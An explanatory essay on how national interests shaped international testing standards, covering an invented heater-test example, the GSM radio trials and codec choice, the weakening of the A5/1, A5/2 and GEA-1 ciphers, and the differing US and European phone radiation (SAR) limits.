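# How national interests shaped the technical content of international testing standards, and what this means for AI evaluation

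## What is an international testing standard, and where can national interests enter it?

A testing standard is an agreed document that specifies what a laboratory measures, by what procedure, on what sample and, often, against what limit. An international testing standard does this for several countries. Such standards cover car exhaust, animal studies of new drugs and radiation from phones. The Cold War powers also negotiated one for measuring the size of nuclear explosions. The details determine which products reach a market and which firms have to redesign theirs, so governments and companies have often fought over them.

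Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, its members' treaty on product rules, compliance with a "standard" is voluntary, while a "technical regulation" binds producers. But a standard becomes binding when a government writes it into law, which *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes as a frequent and growing practice. The treaty also obliges members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A committee's decision about the length of a test can therefore become law in many countries.

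*Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) reports that the United States, China and the European Union have all made standards part of their artificial intelligence (AI) strategies. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, which governments and developers use to judge its risks. Rival states have little experience of agreeing on such tests, although they have spent decades negotiating tests for telephones, drugs, cars and bombs.

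### Six choices inside one test

In this invented example, delegates from two countries are writing a test for portable electric heaters, and the harm they want to prevent is burns to small children who touch the casing. Heater A, from country A, has a metal case that warms slowly and evenly. Heater B, from country B, has a plastic case that stays cool except around the grille. Under the delegates' first draft, a heater runs for 30 minutes in a room at 20 °C and passes if the average temperature of its casing is 65 °C or lower. Heater A averages 58 °C and heater B 48 °C, so both pass. The table shows what happens when the delegates change one of the draft's six choices and keep the other five.

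| Choice | First draft | Alternative | Heater A | Heater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Average casing temperature | Hottest point on the casing | 62 °C, passes | 72 °C, fails |
| Procedure | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 69 °C, fails | 51 °C, passes |
| Sample or conditions | Room at 20 °C | Room at 35 °C | 73 °C, fails | 63 °C, passes |
| Pass limit | 65 °C | 55 °C | 58 °C, fails | 48 °C, passes |
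| Who runs the test | The maker, who chooses where to put the sensors | An outside laboratory, which puts most sensors near the grille | 60 °C, passes | 67 °C, fails |
| Who must accept the result | Both countries | Only the country where the laboratory stands | Passes, but needs a second test to sell in B | Passes, but needs a second test to sell in A |

Each alternative is reasonable, because children touch the hottest point, parents leave heaters on all evening, and some countries are hot. Each change also benefits somebody. A delegate from country A who argues for the hottest point has a sound safety case and a commercial motive, and an observer who hears only the safety case cannot tell how much the motive influenced the delegate's position.

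A cruder method is to require a feature of the home product. If the document required a metal case, heater B would fail however cool it ran. Trade lawyers call that a design requirement, as opposed to a performance requirement such as a maximum temperature. The WTO treaty directs governments to prefer performance requirements wherever appropriate. National interests can also enter through the equipment a test requires. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies, has a policy that its chemical safety tests should not depend on equipment or material from a single source, because everyone running the test would then have to rely on that supplier.

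### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated, in the same laboratory or another. Validity is how well the result tracks the harm or property of interest. The OECD's 2005 guidance on checking new test methods uses the word "relevance" for roughly what we call validity here. Under that guidance, a method must be both reliable and relevant to count as validated.

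A test can be reliable and still give wrong results. Suppose ten models of heater are on sale and four of them burn children in ordinary use. Two laboratories independently put all ten through the first draft of the test and agree on every model, passing eight and failing two. The test is as reliable as it could be, but only one of the two models that failed burns children. The other three dangerous models passed. Each of those passes is a false negative, a result that classifies a harmful product as harmless. The test sorted six of the ten models correctly, the same number an official would get right by approving every heater without testing any.

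Laboratories can establish reliability among themselves by testing the same samples and comparing results. Validity requires evidence from outside the laboratory, in this case records of burns, which is slower and more expensive to collect. The OECD guidance says that confidence grows as the measured effect comes closer to the effect of concern. But it also says that regulators accept many long-established toxicity tests that were never formally validated by present-day criteria.

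Two features of a test strongly affect its validity. The first is representativeness, or how closely the test's conditions or subjects match those in which people will use the product. A test room at 20 °C represents a house in a northern winter well but a tropical house badly. The second is how easily a maker can optimize to the test by designing a product that scores well under test conditions without improving as much in use. A maker who knows that the test lasts 30 minutes can fit a casing that takes 40 minutes to get hot.

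### Ways of sharing a result

States can spare exporters a second test in two main ways. One is harmonization, which replaces differing national test requirements with a shared one. For example, A and B might both adopt the hottest-point test. The other is mutual recognition, an agreement by which one state accepts test results or certificates issued in another. This can work without harmonization, because a laboratory in B can run A's test and officials in A can accept the report. Under the WTO treaty, members are encouraged to negotiate such agreements and should accept foreign results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. Because members make that judgment themselves, they have a good deal of room to refuse.

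Cars show the two routes working together. Under type approval, an authority certifies a sample of a product before the maker may sell the product. Under a 1958 agreement, the British Vehicle Certification Agency's approvals are accepted by other countries that apply the same United Nations vehicle regulation, according to the agency's *UNECE Type Approval*. The main alternative is self-certification, in which the maker declares that the product complies. The 1958 agreement also allows this, according to *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a guide from OICA, the international association of carmakers.

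### What states want from a test

The most familiar national interest is protecting home firms. In 1986 a Japanese product-safety association, at the request of the country's young ski industry, adopted a standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met. The stated reason was that Japanese snow was "different", which would make imported skis unsafe. Büthe and Mattli report that foreign makers had been shut out of the committee, and that when Japan withdrew the standard, after the United States and European governments opened a trade dispute, the selling season was effectively over. *High standards and singular snow* (Nakamoto, 2008) discusses the episode alongside a Japanese minister's argument that Japanese people had trouble with foreign beef because their intestines were longer.

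Exporting states have an interest in cutting their firms' costs, so they usually press for one test in place of several. American and European regulators both took part in agreeing on a "World Side Impact Dummy" in 2004, but in 2010 they still required different crash-test dummies, so makers of cars and airbags had to run at least two sets of tests. A 1998 estimate cited by Büthe and Mattli put American firms' lost sales from divergent standards at $20–40 billion.

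States also have a less visible interest in access to intelligence. A state that listens to telephone calls cares how strong the encryption in a telephone standard is, and one that lets foreign inspectors measure its weapons tests cares what else their instruments might pick up.

States may also have legitimate motives, such as responding to local conditions or protecting their citizens from a danger they take more seriously than their neighbours do. The WTO treaty lets a government depart from an international standard because of "fundamental climatic or geographical factors", and it lists human health and safety among the acceptable aims of a regulation. National security is on the same list, so the text does little to distinguish a safety motive from an intelligence one.

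These legitimate interests look very much like protection of home firms. Suppose country B is hot, and its delegates ask for a test room at 35 °C because their living rooms are that warm. Heater A then fails the test. The delegates made the request in good faith and the local condition is real, but B's industry still profits. The ski standard was easier to judge because the industry had asked for it, the specifications fitted only domestic products, and foreign makers had no seat. Most disputes offer less evidence. The treaty addresses this by requiring a government to explain its regulation when another member asks, and to restrict trade no more than the regulation's purpose requires.

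### Bargaining, or engineering?

Political scientists mostly treat standard-setting as a bargain in which everybody gains from agreement, but not equally. Stephen Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), described this bargain using the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no party can do better without another doing worse. States negotiating over telecommunications and the radio spectrum saw the gains from cooperation but disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose, and their relative power largely determined the choice.

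*Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) starts from a simple game with the same structure, the "Battle of the Sexes", named after a couple who want to go out together but prefer different entertainments. Each country scores the outcomes from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. If both countries adopt the hottest-point test, A scores 4 and B scores 3. If both adopt the three-hour test, the scores are reversed. If each keeps its own preferred test, exporters on both sides pay for testing twice and each country scores 2. If A moves first, by building laboratories for the hottest-point test and writing it into law, B can hold out and score 2 or follow and score 3, so it follows. A then scores 4 instead of the 3 it would get by following B, and much of the politics of standards is a contest to move first.

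The game assumes that both sides prefer any common test to none, which may not be true of rivals. If A would lose valuable intelligence under either common test, or counts B's gain as its own loss, A may do best with no agreement, and better drafting will not change that. Krasner's study includes cases in which states reached no agreement, such as international radio broadcasting, where power was lopsided and states did not share basic principles.

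Büthe and Mattli argue that who gets to move first depends less on power than on how well a country's own institutions fit the international ones. Their main evidence is a 2001–02 survey of 1,385 respondents from firms in five industries in the United States and four European countries. The survey concerns two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together produce about 80 per cent of international product standards. European countries usually have a single national standards body, organized much like ISO, while the United States has hundreds that compete with each other. By the public enquiry stage, the last at which a firm can still influence the text, 83 per cent of European firms typically knew about a forthcoming standard that affected them, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of American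 firms. About 93 per cent of the European respondents thought standards should be developed primarily at the international level, compared with 52 per cent of the Americans.

This is good evidence that a country's influence does not simply follow its size. But it comes from firms' reports about themselves, and it covers private bodies in which governments seldom intervene. Büthe and Mattli suggest that military and economic resources matter more where governments negotiate directly, as they did over nuclear explosions.

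Other scholars argue that engineers settle such matters on merit. Thomas Loya and John Boli argued in 1999 that standard-setting is a search for the best technical solution, and that a shared scientific method lets everyone recognize it. JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy's history *Engineering Rules* (2019) is more cautious but also stresses public spirit. One of its central figures is Olle Sturén, the Swedish engineer who ran ISO from 1968. In MIT Sloan's account, he helped countries from Ghana to China build up their own standards organizations before bringing them into ISO. More recent reports from people Kerry spoke with give this view some support. They said that Chinese participants in international bodies were often constructive, and that attempts to manipulate the process had little success because weak proposals were mostly rejected. These are insiders' judgments of their own institutions,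 so they deserve some discount.

The pure version of the engineering view seems to us untenable.

Plugs and sockets still differ even among countries with the same voltage, and some designs are less safe than others, but nobody wants to bear the cost of replacing every outlet in many countries to adopt a common design. In *Engineers as Visionaries?*, a review of Yates and Murphy's book, Büthe draws on what his engineering colleagues in Munich have told him, which he admits is an unscientific sample. Young engineers join committees expecting an exercise in optimization, and often leave in frustration when they meet commercial interests and coalition-building. *The Politics of International Standardization* (Bjørkholt, 2025) also finds that political, economic and strategic factors drive the work at ISO.

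The two views can be reconciled. ISO and IEC committees work by consensus, which they define as the absence of sustained opposition, and they can overrule an objection that has no technical reasons behind it. This rule stops a delegate who has no argument beyond wanting to favour a home firm, but it does much less to stop one who has a plausible technical argument for the same preference, such as one about room temperature. Engineering limits which tests a committee can defend, but several usually remain, and they favour different firms.

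### The bodies that negotiate the tests

The cases from telephones, medicine and cars involve four other organizations. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, where governments coordinate the use of radio frequencies and agree on technical standards for networks. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), founded in 1988, brings together manufacturers, network operators and public authorities. It took over the European mobile telephone standard GSM.

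The ICH, founded in 1990 by regulators and industry associations from the EU, Japan and the United States, harmonizes drug-testing requirements, including the nine-month animal study. WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, covers vehicle safety, pollution and energy efficiency (UNECE, 2019). It produced the WLTP, the worldwide test procedure for light vehicles.

### Two questions for every case

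Good evidence that a national interest shaped a specific technical detail would be a record of a delegation asking for a particular duration, limit or sample; a reason to think its firms or agencies stood to gain; and a subsequent change in the text. If we know only that the final text suits a country, that country's influence remains a guess, since every alternative in the heater table suits somebody.

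Knowing who influenced a test does not show whether it predicts harm in use. That takes evidence from hospitals, roads or wherever else the product is used. Even if Country A's delegates pushed for the hottest-point test purely to keep heater B out of their market, it would still be a better guide to which heater burns a child than the average-temperature test that both countries could have accepted.

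## How did national interests shape the tests and the encryption of the GSM telephone standard?

GSM is the digital mobile telephone standard that Western Europe's telephone administrations started planning in 1982 and handed to ETSI in 1989. Largely the same countries decided on its radio design and its cipher, which scrambles calls so that eavesdroppers cannot follow them. They chose the radio design after testing rival national prototypes side by side in a French laboratory, but settled the cipher in private. Engineers who took part have since said that Britain wanted the cipher to be weak.

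Most of the administrations were state monopolies that ran and regulated the telephone network. Philippe Dupuis, who headed the French delegation, recalls in *Operators’ cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (2007) that they also protected their national equipment makers. The administrations met in CEPT, a conference of 26 countries whose procedure called for unanimous agreement. Thomas Haug, who chaired CEPT's GSM group for its first ten years, notes in *The Road To GSM* (2007) that CEPT rarely reached unanimity.

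### Eight prototypes in Paris

In 1985 France and West Germany agreed to subsidize four digital radio projects, two at French companies and two at German ones. According to *Power politics*, a chapter of the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson's company history, the "more or less explicit" idea was to give the two countries' industries a lead when orders came in. *Elaboration of NMT and GSM Standards* (Manninen 2002) reports, from the GSM group's archives, that only firms located in France or Germany could take part. The firms also had to promise free licences to any competent company in the CEPT countries, so they could expect a head start but not royalties.

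The main dispute was over the width of the radio channel. In most of the designs, several callers shared a channel by transmitting in turn, a method called time-division multiple access (TDMA). Wideband designs put many calls on a channel about 2 MHz wide, while narrowband designs put fewer on a channel about 300 kHz wide. Two of the four Franco-German projects were wideband. The one with the strongest political backing came from Alcatel/SEL, a French company and its partner in Stuttgart.

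West Germany proposed that the GSM group evaluate the four projects, and the group invited other countries to enter. The Nordic countries entered four prototypes. They had a commercial interest in a narrowband winner, which would let them reuse the infrastructure of NMT, their existing analog mobile network. "For us, winning this competition became crucial," the Swedish engineer Östen Mäkitalo says in Ericsson's *Tests in Paris*.

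The group had set six criteria in autumn 1985, a year before the trials: speech quality, efficient use of the spectrum, the cost of the network, the cost of the phone, suitability for hand-held phones, and flexibility to support new services. A digital system had to match analog systems on all six and clearly beat them on at least one. During 1986 the group added spectrum management and, at Britain's prompting, technical risk. It also decided to choose a type of radio access rather than a company's prototype, so that no firm's design could become the whole standard.

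The trials ran from mid-October 1986 to early January 1987 at the French telecommunications agency's laboratories near Paris, and each candidate had a week. According to Ericsson's *Eight contestants*, engineers measured how much bandwidth each system needed per bit and how much interference it could withstand in several defined scenarios. From these values they calculated how much traffic each system could carry in a given band. Tolerance of interference affects this capacity because it lets an operator place base stations that use the same frequency closer together.

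Elab, a small Norwegian laboratory with no manufacturing capacity, won against large companies. Two of its researchers brought their equipment in two wooden crates, while the large companies came with what one of the researchers remembered as caravans of trucks.

The trials had flaws. Sweden complained that not every candidate got to use the laboratory's fading simulator, which imitates how a signal weakens and recovers as a phone moves, and asked for several laboratories to share the work. Some prototypes were barely finished. Mäkitalo's team dropped its first design at the end of October, built a simpler one, and was still working on the details on the bus to Paris. Mäkitalo admits that the team could not tell the group how untested the system was, because the group would never have let it compete.

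The results still clearly favored narrowband TDMA. Manninen reports that designs giving each call its own frequency failed the cost requirement. The evaluators found little difference between the two kinds of TDMA in speech quality and flexibility, and judged narrowband superior on the other six criteria.

The criteria themselves were not entirely neutral. GSM had at most 25 MHz of spectrum in each direction, and Ericsson's *Wideband versus narrowband* explains that in many countries analog networks already occupied 10 MHz of it. The wideband systems needed blocks of at least 5 MHz, which left those countries three blocks to divide among their operators. That was a severe handicap for them, but it mattered much less to France and West Germany, which had refused to build analog networks in the band. Wideband also suited large cities but cost too much in thinly populated areas, and the Nordic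 countries took for granted that a network would cover their whole population.

So the test reflected some countries' circumstances better than others, much as a hot test room suits a hot country. But the group had required coexistence with analog networks from very early on. Even without the two criteria added in 1986, narrowband leads on four of the original six and ties on the other two. A French or German delegate could fairly have complained about the weight of one criterion, but not about the overall result.

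### From Madeira to Bonn

When the GSM group met in Madeira in February 1987, 13 of the 15 administrations favoured narrowband. France and West Germany held out for wideband, although neither challenged the technical evaluation. Both governments were also divided internally. Haug said that their working level preferred narrowband and their high level preferred wideband. Ericsson's *ERA's proposal* quotes him as saying that French and German engineers effectively admitted the other design was better, but expected to lose their jobs if they went home and announced a Nordic victory. Haug and Ericsson were both on the winning side, which may have biased their accounts, but the archives also show that the two delegations accepted that narrowband would meet their own countries' needs.

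Ericsson's *Diplomacy required* describes how Stephen Temple, the British representative, found a way for the meeting to continue on the "working assumption" of a narrowband system without naming a winner. Engineers could then start on the detailed specifications while the politicians decided.

West Germany was the first to change its position. A week after Madeira, two teams argued the case for each design before the head of the German telecommunications agency in Darmstadt, and on 17 March the minister came out in favour of narrowband. Meanwhile, the German electronics company Siemens, which had stayed out of the Franco-German projects, had negotiated a secret agreement with Ericsson to supply Ericsson's base stations to the German network and later build them under licence. Because a large German company now stood to gain from narrowband, it is hard to say how far the minister was persuaded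 by the Paris measurements and how far he was following a change in the national interest.

France held out longer. Ericsson's *All agreed* attributes the resistance to Alcatel, whose head of mobile technology gave way only after an April seminar in Brussels, where every side advocated narrowband. The ministers of France, West Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom confirmed the choice in Bonn on 19 May 1987.

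France got some technical details in return. Mäkitalo remembers changes to the error correction and the modulation as "trivial improvements" that the Nordic side accepted for the sake of appearances. Dupuis gives more weight to frequency hopping, in which a phone keeps switching frequency during a call so that it does not stay on a bad one. LCT, a company in France, had developed it under one of the four subsidized contracts. The Madeira meeting had already decided that every handset must support hopping and that operators could choose whether to use it. At France's request, the ministers wrote hopping into their agreement so that nobody could reopen the question. Dupuis believes that without it GSM would soon have lost out to a rival technology. Even if he overstates this, a national preference can still improve a standard.

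The trials also left much to negotiation. The number of calls sharing one channel fell from 10–12 in the early designs to eight. The Swedish engineer Mats Nilsson says the delegates settled on that number at a meeting in The Hague, in "something that resembled a farmyard auction".

### The speech codec

A speech codec turns a voice into a stream of bits and back. The experts choosing one for GSM started with 26 candidates, far too many to test, so they allowed each country to nominate one. This made nationality matter more than it needed to, because a country with two good designs had to drop one even if another country's nominee was poor.

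The Finnish entry dropped out early. An Italian laboratory, CSELT, examined the other six in November and December 1986, and the Italian entry was one of two that failed the requirements. That left four, which Manninen reports in order of rank:

| Criterion | West Germany | France | Sweden | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech quality | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Delay | Joint 2nd | Joint 2nd | Joint 2nd | 1st |
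| Complexity | Joint 1st | 4th | Joint 1st | Joint 1st |

The experts could not agree on how to weigh quality against delay and complexity, so they paired the four codecs. One proposal added long-term prediction, a feature of the French codec, to the German codec, which cut the bit rate from 14.77 to 13 kilobits per second. Britain and Sweden proposed combining their codecs into one with a short delay and better sound. The plan was to improve both combinations and compare them again.

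The second comparison never took place, so the British and Swedish engineers lost their chance to show what a combined design could do. At Madeira, less than a month later, the GSM group adopted the Franco-German codec as its working assumption. Manninen's explanation is that the group had decided to press ahead on all fronts instead of refining alternatives in parallel. This is a more ordinary explanation than consolation for France and Germany, which were losing the argument over radio. The choice was also defensible on the measurements available, since the German codec had ranked first or joint first on two of the three criteria.

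The administrations also considered protecting European industry as a whole. At a meeting of technical and patent experts in London in December 1986, some argued that European companies would not invest without some protection from outsiders, and that international trade agreements prevented type approval from providing it. A British plan would have used patents instead, giving members of a "patent club" access to each other's patents on favourable terms and charging everyone else commercial rates. The club failed, probably because the American company Motorola resisted it.

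### What did Britain ask for?

The first GSM cipher, A5/1, scrambles a call with a key, a string of ones and zeros that the phone and the network share. An eavesdropper who finds the key can unscramble the call, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys to try.

*We Were Pressured to Weaken the Mobile Security in the 80's* (Færaas, 2014), an article in the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, is based on interviews with four engineers involved in the design. Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK* gives the account of one of them, the Norwegian Jan Arild Audestad. According to Audestad, the first proposal was a 128-bit key, which the engineers expected to stay secure for 15 years. Britain asked for 48 bits. West Germany objected because it wanted protection against East German spying. The compromise was a 64-bit key whose last ten bits were always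 zero, leaving 54 that could vary.

The last column of this table assumes an invented machine that tries a billion keys a second.

| Key length | Place in Audestad's account | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | First proposal | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |
| 64 bits | Compromise, on paper | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | About 585 years |
| 54 bits | Compromise, in effect | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | About 7 months |
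| 48 bits | British request | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | About 3 days |

If Audestad's figures are right, Britain got most of what it wanted. Fixing ten bits of the key at zero divided the number of possible keys by 1,024. That left 64 times as many keys as Britain had asked for, but only about one for every 10²² in the original proposal.

These accounts may be wrong. Audestad was remembering events from more than 25 years earlier, and Haug's evidence of the motive is second-hand. Haug told Aftenposten that a British delegate had said the secret services wanted weaker security "so they could eavesdrop more easily". Michel Mouly, another member of the team, said that countries outside Western Europe had also been involved, but would not name them. Weaker encryption also had a plausible commercial motive, since strict export controls would have kept phones with 128-bit encryption out of communist Eastern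 Europe.

An earlier account supports part of the story. *A5* (Anderson, 1994), a message that the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson posted to an internet discussion group in June 1994, reported a "terrific row" between NATO signals agencies in the mid-1980s, in which the Germans wanted strong encryption because of their long border with the Eastern bloc and the other countries did not. Anderson was relaying claims from unnamed informants and did not single out Britain. But he posted the message 20 years before the Aftenposten interviews, and it puts West Germany on the same side as they do.

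Anderson put the effective key length even lower, at five bytes (40 bits) at most. That gives about 1.1 trillion keys, which the hypothetical machine would get through in 18 minutes. He based his estimate on an incomplete description of the cipher that had arrived anonymously in two brown envelopes. Audestad's figure is the number of key bits that could vary, whereas Anderson's is a judgment of how much protection the whole cipher gave.

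This is decent evidence that intelligence interests weakened A5/1, but it supports the exact numbers rather less well. Manninen could reconstruct the radio decision from numbered committee documents, while accounts of the cipher decision come mainly from people speaking from memory.

### A weaker cipher for other countries

GSM soon attracted operators outside Europe, but several governments restricted exports of strong encryption, so the operators' association commissioned a second cipher, A5/2. According to ETSI's *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996), the work took place between November 1992 and March 1993. One formal requirement was that export controls in several CEPT countries permit the cipher's use.

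Under the association's policy of March 1993, members of CEPT and full members of COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated their export embargoes, could use A5/1. Countries under a COCOM embargo mostly could not have GSM, although some might receive it with encryption "irreversibly disabled". All other countries got A5/2. A caller's protection thus depended on which country's network carried the call.

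ETSI's group of security experts designed the A5/2 cipher. Two organisations drafted it and five others evaluated it. The evaluators ran 18 statistical tests. During development the cipher failed one test, then passed after the designers changed a parameter. The mathematical analysis found nothing that an eavesdropper could exploit in practice, and every member of the group declared A5/2 suitable for protecting calls. Each member also consulted a national authority, and six authorities gave their approval. ETSI kept the evaluation report secret and released the design only under a confidentiality agreement.

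This evaluation failed to detect that A5/2 was weak. Even if the 18 statistical tests were reliable, they did not measure how much work an eavesdropper would have to do to break the cipher. Barkan, Biham and Keller describe A5/2 as a weakened algorithm, created because A5/1 was under export restrictions. Outsiders eventually reconstructed both ciphers from a GSM phone, and cryptographers then found practical ways to break A5/2.

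### GEA-1

ETSI's experts faced a similar conflict in 1998, when GSM needed a cipher for GPRS, the service that brought mobile data to GSM phones. ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption* (1998) lists the design criteria for the cipher, later known as GEA-1. It was to have a 64-bit key and be as strong as possible while remaining "generally exportable". It was also meant to last at least ten years and protect users about as well as ordinary GSM encryption. ETSI again kept the design and the detailed evaluation confidential.

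Outside researchers published the first analysis 23 years later. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Stennes, Rotella and colleagues, 2021) found that GEA-1 offered about 40 bits of security instead of 64, which makes it roughly 17 million times easier to break than its key length suggests. The researchers also generated random variants of the design to see whether such a weak cipher could arise by accident. XDA Developers' *Report insinuates that early mobile data networks were deliberately backdoored* quotes them as saying that in a million tries they "never even got close".

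ETSI did not dispute this. A spokesperson told the news site Vice that the organisation had followed export control regulations "that limited the strength of GEA-1". TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design* cites a French rule of the period against encryption of more than 40 bits, which matches the measured strength of GEA-1. ETSI's explanation is therefore credible, and it does not require a plot by one intelligence service. It means that export laws, which governments wrote partly to benefit their intelligence services, set the strength of a civilian product.

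The weak cipher put users at risk. Most websites had no encryption of their own at the time, so people browsing over GPRS depended on the network's cipher. They had no way to know that its 64-bit key gave them only 40 bits of protection.

### Why the trials limited national preference and secrecy did not

France and West Germany had subsidies, high-level political support and the home laboratory, but they still lost the argument over radio. The group had settled most of its criteria before anyone knew which candidates would do well, and it measured all of them the same way. The rival teams had good reason to catch any mistake that hurt them. By February 1987, a minister who wanted wideband had to overrule results that the government's own engineers accepted. Opening the trials to competitors was enough to achieve this without public scrutiny.

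No one who evaluated the ciphers had an interest in exposing their weaknesses. The organisations that designed and checked A5/2 answered to the same group and consulted national authorities about the same export laws, while the operators who would have to use it outside Europe had no part in the evaluation. A weak cipher is also harder to notice than poor radio design, which causes dropped calls, because a call sounds the same under a weak cipher as under a strong one. A laboratory can buy a phone and measure its radiation, but outsiders had to obtain or reconstruct a secret design before they could test these ciphers.

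Governments also discouraged outside scrutiny. Anderson wrote in 1994 that the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ had stepped in at the last minute to stop a researcher at Bradford University from presenting an analysis of A5. He added that British officials had first argued that the cipher was too strong to disclose, and then that it was so weak that discussing it might harm export sales.

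Secrecy may not be to blame for all this. West Germany knew what Britain wanted and objected, but by Audestad's account still ended up with 54 bits. ETSI's reports openly state that export rules constrained A5/2 and GEA-1. Publishing the designs would not have changed those rules, and if a public contest had chosen a stronger cipher, many countries could not have bought it.

But the reports left out how much the export rules had weakened the encryption. With that figure, an operator could have asked for stronger encryption and a bank could have added its own. Secrecy probably had little effect on the original bargain over A5/1, but it mattered more afterwards because it kept the people who relied on the weakened encryption from finding out about it.

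### How long the weak ciphers lasted

The industry changed course in 2002. 3GPP, the partnership that had taken over the GSM specifications, agreed to publish all the documents for two new ciphers, A5/3 for calls and GEA3 for data, including the design and evaluation report. Karsten Nohl, a German security researcher, has estimated that A5/3 takes 100,000 times more computing power to crack than A5/1.

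Withdrawing the old ciphers took much longer. Meeting records collected by Osmocom, an open-source mobile communications project, show that Vodafone proposed changes in 2004 to phase out A5/2. According to the minutes, the effect on operators that used only A5/2 was unknown because those operators did not take part in the standards bodies. The operators' association was still working on the withdrawal in 2006. *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm in GSM* (2010) puts the end of its use at about 2005–2007, more than a decade after ETSI's experts had approved it.

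GEA-2, the somewhat stronger successor to GEA-1, lasted even longer. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *IT Security* (2021) reports that the researchers who analysed both ciphers asked ETSI to remove GEA-2 from phones, and that ETSI decided smartphones should no longer support it.

A5/1 was still in use in 2014, when *Computing* named its weakness as one reason the US National Security Agency could listen to Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Deutsche Telekom announced a move to A5/3 after those revelations. In October 2025 ETSI issued a new version of its evaluation report on A5/3 and GEA3, *Specification of the A5/3 encryption algorithms for GSM and ECSD* (2025), so the published ciphers remain part of the maintained standard. It is unclear how many networks still encrypted calls with A5/1 in 2026.

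## Why do phones face different radiation tests in the United States and Europe?

Phones must also pass a radiation test, which any laboratory can repeat without access to a secret design. The United States and the European Union both limit how much radio energy a phone may deliver to its user, and their laboratories now measure it in nearly the same way. But their limits differ, so a phone can meet one and exceed the other.

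Both limits use the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power in watts that each kilogram of tissue absorbs (W/kg). A laboratory cannot put a probe into a living head, so it uses a phantom, a model of the head or body filled with a liquid that absorbs radio waves much as tissue does. The phone transmits into the phantom while a probe takes readings in the liquid, as the German engineering association VDE explains in *DIN EN IEC/IEEE 62209-1528* (2025). The SAR at each point is the liquid's conductivity times the square of the electric field, divided by the liquid's density. With a conductivity of 1 siemens per metre and a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, a field of 40 volts per metre gives 1.6 W/kg.

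The standard phantom is mainly meant to make measurements reliable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which helped develop the American method, expected it to make different laboratories' results for the same phone much more consistent, according to an FDA text that LG reprinted in a phone manual.

### Averaging over 1 gram or 10

A phone's energy is concentrated in a few spots close to the antenna, so a regulator has to decide how much tissue to average it over. The US limit for the head and trunk is 1.6 W/kg, averaged over any 1 gram of tissue, which eCFR's *Radiofrequency radiation exposure limits* defines as a cube. That cube is about 1 cm across. The limit used in Europe is 2 W/kg over 10 grams, a cube just over 2 cm across.

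The table shows values in W/kg for three invented phones. It treats the 10 grams of tissue nearest each phone as ten 1-gram pieces.

| Absorption pattern | Hottest gram | Each of the other nine | Average of all ten | US limit (1.6 over 1 g) | European limit (2.0 over 10 g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even and weak | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Uneven | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Fails | Passes |
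| Even and strong | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Fails | Fails |

The uneven phone scores 5.0 in the United States and 1.4 in Europe. A shopper who compared its European score with the first phone's American score of 1.5 would choose the uneven phone, although the gram of tissue that absorbs the most radiation from it absorbs more than three times as much as with the first phone.

The American limit is stricter, by an amount that depends on how evenly tissue absorbs the energy. If absorption is perfectly even, the European limit allows 1.25 times as much. If all the energy went into one gram, the European limit would allow that gram to absorb 20 W/kg, or 12.5 times as much as the American limit. *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* (Lin, 2025) puts the overall difference at about 2.5 times, which is consistent with the most exposed gram absorbing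 twice the average of the ten grams that include it. James Lin, an engineer at the University of Illinois Chicago, considers both limits inadequate.

If both laboratories hold the phone at the same distance from the body, no phone in this example could pass the American test and fail the European one, because an average cannot exceed the highest value in it. But the distance can differ. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which sets the American limit, did not test phones held directly against the body, as CIO reported. A phone that passes one country's test with a gap between it and the body can fail another country's test if it is held against the body there.

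### Two committees with the same theory of harm

The American limit derives from a 1966 standard intended to prevent heating. Lin traces the early work to a collaboration between the US Navy and what is now the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The IEEE's 1992 edition, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) recognized, used SAR, and in 1996 the FCC made 1.6 W/kg over 1 gram a legal limit. The European limit comes from the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a scientific body founded in 1992. ICNIRP published its figure in 1998, and the Council of the EU recommended it to member states a year later.

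The two committees largely agree on the biology. Both set the threshold of harm at 4 W/kg over the whole body, because a few trained rodents and primates stopped performing their tasks at that level. Both divide this by 50 to get a whole-body limit of 0.08 W/kg for the public. Even the US rules average absorption over 10 grams of tissue for hands, feet and outer ears, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2015).

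There is a scientific case for either cube. Lin cites modelling in which the 1-gram average best predicted temperature rise during exposures of one or two minutes, while an average over about 9 grams was the better predictor after half an hour. But Lin says ICNIRP gave no clear rationale for its choice in 1998, so the scientific case may have been made afterwards.

National interest explains the gap even less well. In 2006 the IEEE's committee switched to 2 W/kg over 10 grams to harmonize standards. American industry groups then urged the FCC to follow, which they would hardly have done if the existing American limit protected American firms. The FCC declined in 2019. A separate limit may raise manufacturers' costs and restrict phone design, according to a law firm's summary, *GAO Recommends that the FCC Reassess Exposure and Testing Requirements* (2012).

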